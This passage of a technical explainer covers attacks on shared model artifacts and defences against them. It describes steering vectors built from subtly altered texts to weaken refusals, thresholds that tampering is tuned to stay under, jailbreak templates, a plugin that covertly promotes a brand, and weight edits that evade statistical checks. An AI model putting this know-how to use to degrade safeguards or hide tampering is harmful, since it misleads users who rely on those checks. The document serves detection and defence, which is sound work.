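To test whether reading the texts would help, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to flag anything harmful, manipulative or apparently tampered with. The model flagged all 128 harmful prompts in a control set, none of the 128 harmless ones and none of the clean texts. It flagged 17 of the 960 altered texts (1.8 per cent). Eleven of those 17 were versions of a single text in which the new words happened to read badly.

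A user who rejected a whole bundle over one flagged text could get more out of this check than the 1.8 per cent suggests. The 960 texts make up 24 bundles, so there were about 0.7 flags per bundle, and this rule would have caught some of the 24, perhaps a good share. Clean texts produced no false alarms. However, a publisher can run the same reader model before uploading and remove whatever it flags, which would leave the vector's direction nearly unchanged. People might notice oddities that the model missed, but the team did not test human readers.

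### Projecting out the refusal direction

The remedy from the two-dimensional example also works on real models, if the user can find the direction that controls refusals. Aidakhmetov and colleagues estimated it with a method that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024, which uses the same mean-difference formula on a different set of texts:

r = (average hidden state for harmless prompts) − (average hidden state for harmful prompts)

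They used 128 prompts of each kind. Adding r to the hidden state makes a harmful prompt look more like a harmless one to the later layers, so the model refuses less often. The team calls r the anti-refusal direction; many other papers use its opposite and call that the refusal direction. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, the following operation removes it from a steering vector:

v′ = v − (v · r̂) r̂

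The term v · r̂ measures how far v extends along r. Subtracting that multiple of r̂ from v, an orthogonal projection, leaves a vector v′ at right angles to r, so cos(v′, r) = 0. A user can do this at home, since estimating r takes 256 short runs of the model and the subtraction takes one line of arithmetic. The prompts for those runs should not come from the bundle's publisher, who could supply ones that give a misleading r.

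Across the eight combinations, the clean vectors had cosines with r between −0.10 and 0.10, while the altered vectors averaged 0.22 to 0.59. Projection lowered compliance with harmful prompts under the altered vectors by 27 percentage points on average. This closed about 82 per cent of the compliance gap between the altered and clean vectors, and in three combinations compliance fell to the clean level or below. The advertised effect changed by at most 9 points.

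The projection keeps most of a vector's length, which helps explain why the advertised effect survived. A vector with a cosine of 0.59 to the removed direction keeps 81 per cent of its length, and one with a cosine of 0.22 keeps 98 per cent. The attribute loses little as long as it depends mainly on other directions. Clean vectors barely changed, so a user could apply the projection to every downloaded vector without first judging whether it is suspicious. The projected vector will no longer match the equivalence certificate or the publisher's hash, so the user should check both before the projection and record a new hash afterwards.

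A simpler defence is a cosine threshold, where the user or the download site rejects any vector whose cosine with r is above a fixed limit. A publisher who knows the limit might look for altered texts that stay under it. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested this evasion on lowercase text for Llama 3.1 8B, the combination in which the original attack had done the most harm. Compliance with harmful prompts was 5.7 per cent with a limit of 0.10 and 8.3 per cent with a limit of 0.30, compared with 4.3 per cent for the clean vector and 55 per cent for the unrestricted attack.

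These results are encouraging, but they come from one model, one attribute and one method of altering the texts. That method reached a cosine of only 0.21 under the limit of 0.30, so a better search might have done more damage within the limit. The right limit may also differ between bundles. In another of the eight combinations, harmful compliance rose by at least 19 points with an average cosine of just 0.22.

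The test also favoured the projection, because the altered vectors pointed towards r and the team removed exactly that direction. The defence would have less to remove if a publisher weakened refusals along some other direction.

### Honest vectors can weaken refusals too

Compliance with harmful prompts may not be a reliable test for malice. In the experiment, one clean vector led to compliance with 25 per cent of the harmful prompts, more than the least harmful altered vector did. Other studies show that this is common.

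In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (ACL 2026), Li, Fastowski and colleagues examined ordinary steering vectors on six models with 3 to 32 billion weights. They computed vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, none of which is explicitly about refusing. They then measured how often the steered models gave unsafe answers to 100 harmful requests, both as written and inside two simple jailbreak templates, standard wordings that try to talk a model out of refusing.

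Depending on the trait, steering raised the share of unsafe answers by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The shifts were mostly below 15 points with the plain requests, but increases often exceeded 30 with the templates. A vector's name did not reliably predict its effect. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made models less safe, as one might expect, but a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made them safer.

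The vector's direction was a much better predictor. Li and colleagues measured each vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction and compared it with the change in unsafe answers as they varied the vector's strength. With one of the templates, the cosine explained at least 85 per cent of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest, which had 3 billion weights. Within the Qwen family, the effect grew with model size. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion weights, and these results give no reason to expect larger ones to be more resistant.

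Formatting vectors can have the same problem. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that jailbreaks became more effective with vectors computed from entirely benign data, including vectors that make a model write in JSON (a common data format). Attack success rates with such vectors exceeded 80 per cent on standard tests.

Even a random steering vector can make a model comply with harmful requests. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random vectors to models that had refused every harmful request in the test. Compliance rose to between 1 and 13 per cent, depending on the model and the prompt. The team then tried 1,000 directions that an interpretability tool had linked to particular concepts inside Llama 3.1 8B. Of these, 817 made the model comply with at least one of 100 harmful requests. One was a "Portuguese" direction, which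 did make the model answer in Portuguese but also turned a refusal into compliance. The steering was weak enough to leave general ability almost intact, as random vectors of the same strength lowered the model's score on a standard knowledge test by less than 1 per cent.

A user who finds that a vector weakens refusals has a good reason not to use it, but no proof that the publisher intended that effect. An innocent choice of texts, or applying the vector too strongly, could produce the same result. Intent matters if the user wants to report the publisher or is deciding whether to trust the publisher's other uploads.

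Aidakhmetov and colleagues conclude that shared vectors should be tested on harmful prompts as well as on the prompts they are meant for. Public sets of harmful prompts include JailbreakBench, which Li's and Korznikov's teams both used. A small test would have been enough to detect the malicious bundles. If a model steered with a vector complies with 20 per cent of harmful prompts, the chance of seeing at least one compliant answer in 20 independent tries is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 per cent. Running the same prompts without the vector shows how the base model behaves by itself. The test covers only the kinds of request the user tries.

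### When one direction is not enough

Projection worked much less well on ordinary vectors than on the malicious ones. When Li and colleagues removed the refusal direction from their vectors, the average shift in unsafe answers, in either direction, shrank by only 11 to 25 per cent, depending on the model. The contrast with the 82 per cent for the malicious bundles is large, although that figure measures something different because it compares altered vectors with clean ones. Projection probably worked better on the malicious vectors because the altered texts had concentrated the harm along the direction that the defence removed, whereas the harm from an ordinary vector may be spread over several directions.

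Li and colleagues offer two explanations for what remained. One is that refusal depends on more than one direction, so a vector at right angles to r can still interfere with it. The other is that later layers transform the hidden state, so a vector with no refusal component at layer 18 may gain one a few layers later.

Good evidence supports the first explanation. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models involves cones of directions with up to five dimensions. Any direction inside such a cone can strengthen or weaken refusals.

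In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) estimated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that involved crime or hate speech, were incomplete, or were beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to right angles. Removing the safety direction from the model's hidden states suppressed most safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the requests in the other categories. A user's estimate of r therefore depends on which refused prompts went into it. Adding any one of the directions made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, so the directions do have something in common.

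In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, a follow-up to the study of ordinary vectors, Li and Kasneci (2026) still remove a single direction rather than taking the obvious step of projecting out several. Their method, CAST, uses optimisation to find, for each vector, the direction whose removal does most to restore refusals of harmful prompts. The steering effect must stay close to the original, and the model must not refuse more harmless prompts than it did without steering.

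The tests covered vectors for three traits on three models, using seven kinds of harmful prompt, from plain requests to automated jailbreaks. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No steering | Ordinary vector | Standard refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
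| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the standard direction helped noticeably only on Qwen2.5 14B, while removing the learned one brought all three models close to or below their unsteered level. On average, the cleaned vectors kept 88 per cent of the intended effect on Qwen2.5 14B and slightly more than 100 per cent on the other two models. Cleaning also made the models refuse harmless but delicate questions slightly more often, by up to about 4 percentage points on Llama.

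In a test on one vector, removing two learned directions instead of one made attacks slightly less successful but cut the steering effect by more than half. Removing four or eight directions gave no better balance between reducing attacks and preserving the steering effect.

CAST is more demanding for a home user than a simple projection. It requires prompts that bring out the vector's intended effect, as well as harmful and harmless prompts. It also calculates how small changes in the vector affect the model's output, which takes more memory than just running the model. Li and Kasneci tested it only on ordinary vectors. It might also clean vectors made from deliberately altered texts, but this hasn't been shown.

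### Aims other than suppressing refusals

All of these defences assume that the user knows what kind of harm to look for. Refusal is a convenient case because researchers have studied it closely, harmful prompts are easy to find and a refusal is easy to recognise. A publisher might instead want the model to recommend a product, slant its political answers or write insecure code. The user would have to suspect the particular aim and would need a different set of contrasting prompts for each one. Aidakhmetov and colleagues studied only refusal and list other aims as open questions.

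Yan and colleagues built a steering plugin, a package that can do more than add one fixed vector, and advertised it as making a model refuse harmful requests more reliably. On Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the refusal rate from 84 to 98 per cent. With the plugin, the model also mentioned Coca-Cola in 98 per cent of its answers to neutral consumer questions, up from 27 per cent.

A user who tested this plugin on harmful prompts would conclude that it had made the model safer. A few ordinary questions about soft drinks might reveal the problem, but the user would have to think to ask them. The result shows that a good refusal score is weak evidence about the model's other behaviour. It does not show that an ordinary steering bundle with a valid equivalence certificate could hide a similar problem, because the plugin is more complex than a mean-difference vector.

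### Robust averaging and writing one's own texts

Another approach is to make the calculation less sensitive to bad texts, which doesn't require knowing what those texts are meant to achieve. The formula for v uses ordinary averages, which a few extreme values can shift a lot. Robust averages limit this influence. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on steering data in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*.

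They used three models with 3 to 7 billion weights and six traits, with 800 pairs of texts for each. They then corrupted a growing share of the pairs by putting in random text, swapping the texts with and without the trait, or substituting pairs for a different trait. Corrupting up to 10 to 20 per cent of the pairs had little effect. Beyond that, swapped pairs often weakened the steering considerably. Pairs for a different trait could do more harm, because they also made the vector produce that trait.

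The most successful remedy was an average that Lee and Valiant devised. It starts from the ordinary average, gives less weight to points far from the centre, and averages again. This repaired most of the damage and hardly changed vectors from clean data.

The robust average was unreliable when the unwanted trait resembled the intended one. For example, the vectors for seeking power and seeking wealth have a cosine similarity of 0.77. When Anderson and colleagues mixed power-seeking pairs into the wealth-seeking data, the robust average treated good pairs as outliers and ended up closer to the unwanted trait than the ordinary average did. Most of the other robust methods gave almost the same result as an ordinary average, and some found no outliers at all. Using about 8,000 pairs instead of 800 did not solve the problem.

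There is little reason to expect robust averaging to help much against the malicious bundles of Aidakhmetov and colleagues, although neither team tried it on them. The method relies on most of the examples being good. These bundles had about 120 replaced words spread over 40 texts, with no more than five in any one text, so more than half of the texts must have changed. Each changed text contributed a little to the harmful direction, so none had to stand out. There are also only 20 texts on each side, which is too little data to show clearly what a normal text looks like across thousands of dimensions.

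For simple attributes, anyone who can recompute a vector can instead compute a new one from their own texts. For example, a user can quickly write twenty requests, each with and without an instruction to answer in Spanish, and run the same code on them. This avoids using the publisher's texts, which may contain hidden changes. It is less practical for attributes that are hard to put into words or that need thousands of examples. The user would still need to test the new vector on harmful prompts, since texts without hidden changes can also produce a vector that weakens refusals.

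## Rebuilding quantised weights from their source

A user can check a quantised model the same way as a steering vector, by repeating the publisher's computation and comparing the results. This would matter to far more people, because most people who run models on their own computers use a quantised copy. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, counted over 200,000 GGUF builds on Hugging Face. They also found that Ollama, a popular program based on llama.cpp, downloads a 4-bit version by default for the three models they name. According to Hugging Face, Ollama also defaults to a 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, when a user loads a Hugging Face repository that includes it.

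The developer's signature covers only the original weights, and whoever converted them can sign an altered file as easily as a faithful one. Someone therefore has to repeat the conversion to check whether the 4-bit file came from the signed original.

### What goes into a quantised file

According to the documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize* tool, a script first converts the developer's files into a 16-bit GGUF file, which the tool then compresses. The result depends on five inputs.

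| Input | What it determines | Where a user can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Source weights | The values to compress | The developer's page, or a 16-bit file from the publisher |
| Recipe | The precision of each part of the model | The header of the quantised file |
| Calibration data | Which rounding errors the tool tries hardest to avoid | The publisher's page, if the publisher shares them |
| Software environment | How the computer rounds during the conversion | The llama.cpp release is sometimes on the model card; the rest is almost never public |
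| Tokenizer, chat template and other metadata | How text becomes tokens and prompts | Inside the quantised file |

A model's weights are divided into several hundred tensors, most of them matrices. A label such as Q4_K_M stands for a standard quantisation recipe that gives some tensors more bits than others, but publishers can override the recipe for any tensor.

Calibration data usually take the form of an importance matrix. To make one, the publisher runs the model on a sample text while a llama.cpp tool adds up the squares of the inputs to each tensor. Weights that multiply large inputs have more influence on the output, so the quantiser prioritises their accuracy.

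### Why two honest conversions can differ

For each small block of weights xᵢ in the 4-bit format, the quantiser looks for a shared scale s and whole numbers qᵢ that minimise the error

Σᵢ wᵢ (xᵢ − s·qᵢ)²

Here wᵢ is the importance of weight i, taken from the importance matrix if there is one. The format also stores an offset for each block, which is left out here. The quantiser tries different scales and keeps the one with the smallest error.

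When two scales are almost equally good, the choice between them may depend on how the computer rounds. Some processors can calculate a·b + c in one fused operation and round once. Others multiply, round, add and round again. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. With two roundings, the product 5.6088 becomes 5.61 and the answer is 0.01. With the fused operation, the answer is 0.0088. A similar discrepancy in a much later digit can lead two computers to select different scales.

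A different scale can then change the stored whole numbers. A weight of 0.35 divided by a scale of 0.101 is 3.47, which rounds to 3. With a scale of 0.099 it is 3.54, which rounds to 4. Real scales differ by much less, so the stored number changes only for weights close to a rounding boundary.

This problem also occurs outside language models. *Reproducible floating-point results*, a paper on the C++ programming language, describes banks whose managers approve figures from one type of computer and then get different figures from another.

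Liu and Tsai measured the effect by quantising one 16-bit file of Qwen2.5 1.5B, an Alibaba model, on an Apple computer and on a Linux computer with an x86 processor, the type that Intel and AMD make. Repeated runs of the same program on the same machine always gave identical files. But three of the four formats, including Q4_K_M, gave different files on the two machines. The fourth, an 8-bit format that involves no search for scales, gave identical files. All the differences were in the weights, and the metadata was identical.

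The cause was a setting of the compiler, the program that turns llama.cpp's source code into processor instructions. By default, the Apple compiler used fused operations in the quantising code, while the x86 version did not. When Liu and Tsai switched off fused operations with the option -ffp-contract=off, all four formats became identical on both machines. The change did not measurably reduce quality. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 with the option and 10.744 without it, a difference within the margin of error.

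### The missing records

Liu and Tsai then checked whether publishers give enough information for an exact rebuild, and found that none of the 198 repositories they examined did. They started with the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads on Hugging Face in August 2026, two of which had no usable files. For each of the rest, they read the model card and the header of one representative file. A repository would have passed if an outsider could obtain the source weights and any calibration file, and if the publisher had recorded the llama.cpp release and the environment in which it was built.

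This result was partly inevitable, since GGUF has no standard field for the build environment. But even on the model cards, publishers named the llama.cpp release in only 19 of 198 cases, and they never named the compiler, the type of processor or the setting for fused operations.

Sources were much easier to find. For 148 of the repositories, an outsider could obtain the full-precision weights and any calibration file on record. That figure is an upper limit because it may count the parent's weights instead of the fine-tuned model's own, and it counts a file as uncalibrated if the publisher has removed the calibration record. In 111 cases, the repository itself contained a full-precision GGUF file.

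The score of zero reflects the documentation, and it may still be possible to rebuild these files. A user can try a few likely environments and check whether any of them reproduces the published bytes. A match would be convincing evidence even if the user had guessed the environment.

### Rebuilding eight files

Liu and Tsai tested how far guessing goes by trying to rebuild eight files from four of the 198 repositories. All four belong to bartowski, a prolific publisher of quantised models who discloses more than most. The files were the 4-bit Q4_K_M and 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5 7B and of Qwen3.5 with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights. The team compared hashes of the tensors instead of the whole files, because the quantiser writes the calibration file's path on the publisher's disk into the metadata.

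The team reproduced only one of the eight files, the 8-bit version of the 7B model, using the release named on the card, the published calibration file and the standard recipe. Most of the others matched once the team also knew the compiler setting and bartowski's actual recipe, which for the Qwen3.5 models kept some tensors at 32 bits and raised others to 5, 6 or 8. The table shows how many of the 335 tensors in the smallest model's 4-bit file matched under each combination.

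| Build of llama.cpp | Standard recipe | bartowski's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, default setting | 140 | 193 |
| Apple with fused operations off, or x86 | 260 | 335 |

With both supplied, seven of the eight files matched on the x86 machine and five on the Apple machine. Two of the 8-bit files failed on the Apple machine because of a single tensor with blocks of zeros. The two processors round 0/0 differently, so the stored bytes differed even though the weights they represented were equal.

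The 4-bit version of the 7B model did not match on either machine. The llama.cpp release used to make it adapts the quantising code to the processor of the machine that compiles it, and none of the six configurations the team tried reproduced more than 170 of the model's 339 tensors. A user checking an older file may therefore have to guess the publisher's exact hardware.

A home user with an x86 computer has a good chance of rebuilding the weights in a recent file. The quantised file's header lists the precision of every tensor, and the *quantize* tool has an option for setting each one. Copying these settings from the file under test lets a dishonest publisher choose the precision of each tensor, but once the precision and the other inputs are fixed, the publisher cannot choose individual weights.

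### The calibration file has to come from the publisher

Liu and Tsai used bartowski's own importance matrix in these trials. They also tried to recompute the matrix for the smallest Qwen3.5 model from the same text, using the same llama.cpp release. The new matrix had the same 186 entries, calculated from the same numbers of tokens, but the importance values in every entry differed slightly, by a median of about 0.005 per cent.

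Turning off fused operations did not help, and the results from the Apple and x86 processors differed from each other and from the published file. Calculating the matrix involves adding a huge number of values, which different hardware may add in a different order. llama.cpp's documentation recommends using a graphics card for speed, so bartowski may well have used one. The team tested only ordinary processors and could not establish the cause.

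These differences were tiny, but they changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantised file. An exact rebuild therefore requires the publisher's own importance matrix. A hash of that matrix can show that the publisher has not replaced it since the hash was taken, but not that it came from the stated text or is harmless.

### Comparing files that do not match exactly

If no rebuild gives the same bytes, a user can check whether the differences look like rounding or tampering. Liu and Tsai compared the two on Qwen2.5 1.5B. Changing the compiler setting altered 0.22 per cent of the weights in the 4-bit file, typically by about 1.4 per cent of the standard deviation of the weights in the same tensor. Tampering that changes a stored whole number by one moves the weight by a full quantisation step, typically about 27 per cent of the standard deviation.

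Because these sizes are so different, a user can count the weights that differ by more than a tenth of a standard deviation. If the user knew which two environments were involved, this count reliably detected random one-step changes to as few as 0.02 per cent of a tensor's weights in the most favourable case. A user who had to allow for all five known pairs of environments that the team measured could reliably detect changes only if they affected about 0.2 per cent of the weights or more. Changes to fewer weights could be mistaken for ordinary rounding, so about 2 million altered weights could go undetected in a model of this size.

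Counting differences can miss a handful of large changes, so the team also measured the largest single difference in each file. In honest rebuilds, it never exceeded 2.36 standard deviations. Moving one weight as far as the format allows produced a difference of at least 2.40. The margin is thin, and it was tested on only six pairs of environments and one family of models, so I don't expect the same threshold to hold for every model.

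Neither measure detected edits chosen for their effect. Liu and Tsai made small edits meant to promote one word, keeping each below the threshold for counting, then checked the model's answers to three prompts. Two answers changed as intended. For example, the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". A statistical comparison can therefore catch careless or random tampering, but of the results here, only an exact match rules out a deliberate edit.

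### Checking a sample of the file

Another possible shortcut is to rebuild only part of the file and require an exact match there. The 4-bit format groups its blocks into units of 256 weights, which a user could sample at random. If a file has N units, someone has altered m of them and the user checks k, the probability of finding at least one altered unit is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With ten units, one of them altered and three checked, C(9, 3) is 84 and C(10, 3) is 120, so P is 1 − 84/120, or 30 per cent.

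A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million units. The table shows how many of them a user must check to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the tampering.

| Altered units | Units to check | Share of the file |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,100 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 800,000 | 3% |
| 10 | 7 million | 26% |
| 1 | 25.7 million | 95% |

A user can detect widespread tampering by rebuilding a small sample of the file, but must rebuild much more of it to detect a small edit reliably. The edits that made the model call "hot" the opposite of "hot" would fit in six units, so a user would have to rebuild about 39 per cent of the file to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting them.

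Sampling may not even reduce the amount the user has to download. The user needs the source weights for the sampled units and must know they are genuine. If the developer has signed a single hash of the whole source, the user has to download all 14 gigabytes to check it, and might as well then rebuild the entire file.

### Letting other people do the rebuilding

A user who has quantised the source weights no longer needs the stranger's file. The new copy is just as small, and the user knows how it was made. It doesn't have to match the stranger's file, so the user can choose any recipe and calibration text. This is the simplest protection for anyone with enough disk space and memory for the 16-bit version. Some developers publish their own conversions, so users don't have to make them. IBM's *gguf* repository, for example, contains an automated process that converts, tests and uploads the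 company's Granite models.

Most people download a quantised file to avoid handling the larger original, so rebuilding is useful to them mainly if someone else does it and publishes the result. Liu and Tsai propose a system for this, modelled on an existing one for ordinary software, in which outsiders recompile published programs and check that the results match the official files. Debian, a version of Linux, tests whether its packages allow this by building each one twice under deliberately different conditions. In one release, over 96 per cent of packages come out identical.

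In the proposed system, whoever quantises a model signs a manifest that specifies all five inputs:

- a hash of the source weights
- the recipe for every tensor
- the exact calibration file, identified by its hash
- the llama.cpp release, compiler settings and type of processor
- the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata.

Independent rebuilders then repeat the conversion and publish signed reports of a match or mismatch in a public log. The log only allows additions, so nobody can quietly delete a report. A user looks up the hash of the downloaded file and reads the results without rebuilding it.

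One honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false file, provided that following the manifest correctly can produce only one file. Rebuilders could lie, but anyone who doubted a report could repeat the computation from the manifest. The user still has to trust that somebody honest has checked the file. With over 200,000 builds on Hugging Face, rebuilders would probably concentrate on the popular ones and might never check an obscure adapter merged into an obscure model.

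Parts of this system exist. The ggufpacker tool records the inputs for files quantised with it and checks that different machines produce the same bytes. A proposal to turn off fused operations by default in llama.cpp's quantising code was still awaiting a decision in September 2026. Liu and Tsai found that none of the signing and record-keeping standards they examined requires the calibration file or enough detail about the environment. For instance, Sharif's draft chain of signed records includes a hash of the quantising program, which identifies the program but is not enough to build an equivalent one on a different computer.

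### Exact copies that do not work

Even a perfect match does not show that the model works well. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 305 files from Ollama's official library, covering every eligible version of 15 model families that can write code. Each file first attempted 15 easy programming tasks. Patodiya then ran HumanEval+, a standard benchmark of 164 Python tasks, on the files that failed almost all of the easy tasks while more precise versions of the same model did well.

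Seven of the 305 files barely worked. Six of them solved none of the 164 tasks, and the seventh solved six. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with at most 4 billion weights, so none were the 4-bit files that most people use. The broken models still produced text at normal speed. One was asked for a function that returns the length of a string, and it wrote an introduction, the function's first line and a description, but no working code.

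To check whether file corruption was the explanation, Patodiya downloaded the original weights for five of the seven files (four versions of Qwen2.5-Coder 3B and one of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini) and quantised them again without calibration. Patodiya did not rebuild the other two, which came from a Llama model whose weights require a licence agreement. Once the Phi rebuild used the same precision for each tensor as Ollama's file, all five rebuilds matched Ollama's files in every tensor, which showed that Ollama had distributed exactly what the conversion produces for those five.

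These matches also suggest that weights can be rebuilt even when records are missing. Ollama's pages did not state the recipe, and Patodiya probably used a newer version of llama.cpp than Ollama had. The task was easier because the quantisation used no calibration, so there was no importance matrix to obtain.

Most of the broken files had failed for lack of calibration. When Patodiya added an importance matrix and kept everything else the same, the 2-bit Qwen file went from solving none of the tasks to solving between 106 and 113, depending on the calibration text. Two of the three 3-bit Qwen files rose from zero to between 76 and 89, but the third solved at most 30, and Phi-3.5-mini improved only modestly. The recipe alone was not enough to predict which model would break, because the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, quantised the same way without calibration, still passed at least 13 of the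 15 easy tasks at every level.

An earlier version of the study wrongly reported Ollama's Qwen and Phi conversions as defective, because Patodiya had compared them with calibrated files from another publisher and saw that those worked. A user who compares two downloads labelled as the same 2-bit model could easily make this mistake, since the label does not show whether either publisher used calibration.

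A fault can also lie outside the weights. Two files of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B from a Hugging Face publisher contained no chat template, so Ollama used a generic one that did not suit the model. They solved 16 and 18 of the 164 tasks. With the right template and the same weights, they solved 98 and 101. Rebuilding the files and comparing only the tensors would not have revealed the missing template.

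A quantised file is faithful if it is exactly what the stated conversion produces from the stated source. It is functional if it does the job the user wants. The broken Qwen files were faithful but not functional. The file with the "hot" edit no longer matched its source, so it was not faithful, but it would probably have handled most ordinary requests normally. Users need to check both properties. Testing function is often quicker, as Patodiya's 15 tasks took a median of 30 seconds per file on one graphics card. None of the 66 files that passed them and went on to further tests turned out to be non-functional, although they may have had milder faults.

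### Rebuilding from a harmful source

If the source weights contain a backdoor, an honest conversion will usually carry it into the quantised file. Anyone who rebuilds the file honestly will reproduce the backdoor and report a match. The same applies to models that someone has prepared to misbehave only after quantisation, because anyone who follows the recipe will produce a model that misbehaves in the same way.

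The value of a match therefore depends on whose weights the rebuild started from. Often the starting point is the publisher's own 16-bit file, which could differ from the developer's release. Liu and Tsai tested that earlier step once, for Qwen2.5 1.5B, and reproduced bartowski's 16-bit file exactly from Alibaba's weights. When both steps match, the user needs to trust only Alibaba. For a stranger's fine-tune, the same stranger trained the source weights, so rebuilding the file gives the user no reason to trust those weights.

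## Statistical tests that two models behave alike

A user who cannot rebuild a quantised file exactly can still compare its behaviour with the original's. Publishers usually compare the two by benchmark score. In a model card, they might report 80 per cent for the original and 78 per cent for the quantised copy, and call the loss negligible. The two scores alone seldom justify that claim, because they don't show how many questions the models answered or how often their answers differed.

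### Finding no difference and showing equivalence

Suppose a user puts the same 100 questions to the original model and the copy. Only the original is right on 10 questions, and only the copy is right on 8. McNemar's test, the standard one for paired results like these, uses only those 18 questions. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 8 would happen about 81 per cent of the time, so the result is not evidence of a difference.

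This result is weak evidence that the copy matches the original, because a test of 100 questions can detect only a large difference. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 5, so the copy could be much less accurate.

To show that two models are equivalent, the tester first sets an equivalence margin, the largest difference they will accept. They then assume that the models differ by at least that much and check whether the data refute this assumption. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST), which *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) credits to Schuirmann's work of 1981 and 1987. With a margin of 2 points, the tester uses one test to try to rule out that the copy is worse by 2 points or more, and the other to try to rule out that it is better by 2 points or more. If the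 tester can rule out both at the 5 per cent level, they can declare the models equivalent within 2 points. This amounts to checking that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies between −2 and +2.

The copy in the example fails the equivalence test because its interval runs from −9 to +5 points. The user has shown neither a difference nor equivalence and needs to test more questions. Widening the margin to 10 points would produce a pass, but almost any result would pass with a wide enough margin, so the user has to set the margin before seeing the result.

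### How many questions a test needs

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of test items:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √churn / margin)²

Churn is the share of items on which one model is right and the other wrong, 18 per cent in the example above. Each item contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the difference between the scores, so when gains and losses balance, the variance of these contributions equals the churn. The 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent error level, and the 0.842 is meant to give an equivalent model an 80 per cent chance of passing.

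Singh's main example compares two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5 7B, made with the popular quantisation methods GPTQ and AWQ, on 1,000 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The versions scored 74.28 and 73.70 per cent, a gap of 0.58 points. However, 9.12 per cent of the items went from right to wrong between the first version and the second, and 8.54 per cent went the other way, so churn was 17.66 per cent. For a margin of 2 points,

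n = (2.487 × √0.1766 / 0.02)² ≈ 2,730

The test would therefore need nearly three times as many problems as it had.

Even 2,730 problems are too few for an 80 per cent chance of passing. The value 0.842 gives an 80 per cent chance of passing each test, but the model has to pass both. If the true difference is zero, the model fails one test by chance 20 per cent of the time and the other a further 20 per cent, so it passes both only 60 per cent of the time. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 corrects this and raises the requirement to about 3,780 problems. The table applies both versions of the calculation to the typical churn that Singh found between compressed models and their originals, again with a margin of 2 points and no true difference.

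| Benchmark | Typical churn | Items, formula as published | Items, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 |
| All benchmarks | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 |

GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs about a third as many items, because compression changes fewer of its results. Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed in every case. A real difference between the models also means more items are needed, because it uses up part of the margin. If one of the two Qwen versions were truly 1 point worse, the user would need about 10,900 problems.

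A small benchmark can show that two models score alike only to within a wide margin. Patodiya's 164 programming tasks were enough to find files that barely worked, but with churn (the share of tasks that only one of the two models passes) of 12 per cent, they could show equivalence only to within about 8 percentage points.

The test needs fewer questions when both models answer the same ones. If each Qwen version had answered a separate set of problems, the published formula would give about 5,950 problems per version instead of 2,730.

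### Churn in published results

To see how common churn is, Singh collected 1,707 comparisons, each of a compressed model with its original on one task, for models with 1.3 to 405 billion weights. Most came from an archive of community quantisations of 2023-era models, and the other 309 came from Neural Magic and Red Hat's releases of Llama 3.1. The median churn was 12 per cent, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, on a task of 198 questions, each model answered 34 correctly that the other got wrong.

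Churn and accuracy changes were both about a third as large in the newer releases as in the older ones, so the ratio of churn to accuracy change was nearly the same. The ratio should not be treated as a constant, though, because chance inflates the accuracy change in short tests. The same models would probably show a higher ratio on longer tests.

Only 4.9 per cent of the older comparisons and 17.2 per cent of the newer ones passed an equivalence test with a 2-point margin. McNemar's test detected a difference in 26.5 per cent of the older comparisons and 6.1 per cent of the newer ones. Most of the rest were inconclusive, like the example with 100 questions. People chose which results to publish, so these may not represent quantised models in general.

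A user who only wants the same average quality can tolerate churn, but one who has checked that the original handles 50 particular documents correctly should check the copy on those documents again.

### Sixteen claims of equivalence

Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. The claims came from method papers, official model cards and software vendors' documentation. None declared a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a measured result, such as the percentage of the original score that the model kept. None of the sources released item-by-item results for the tasks in question, so outsiders could not calculate churn or run a paired test.

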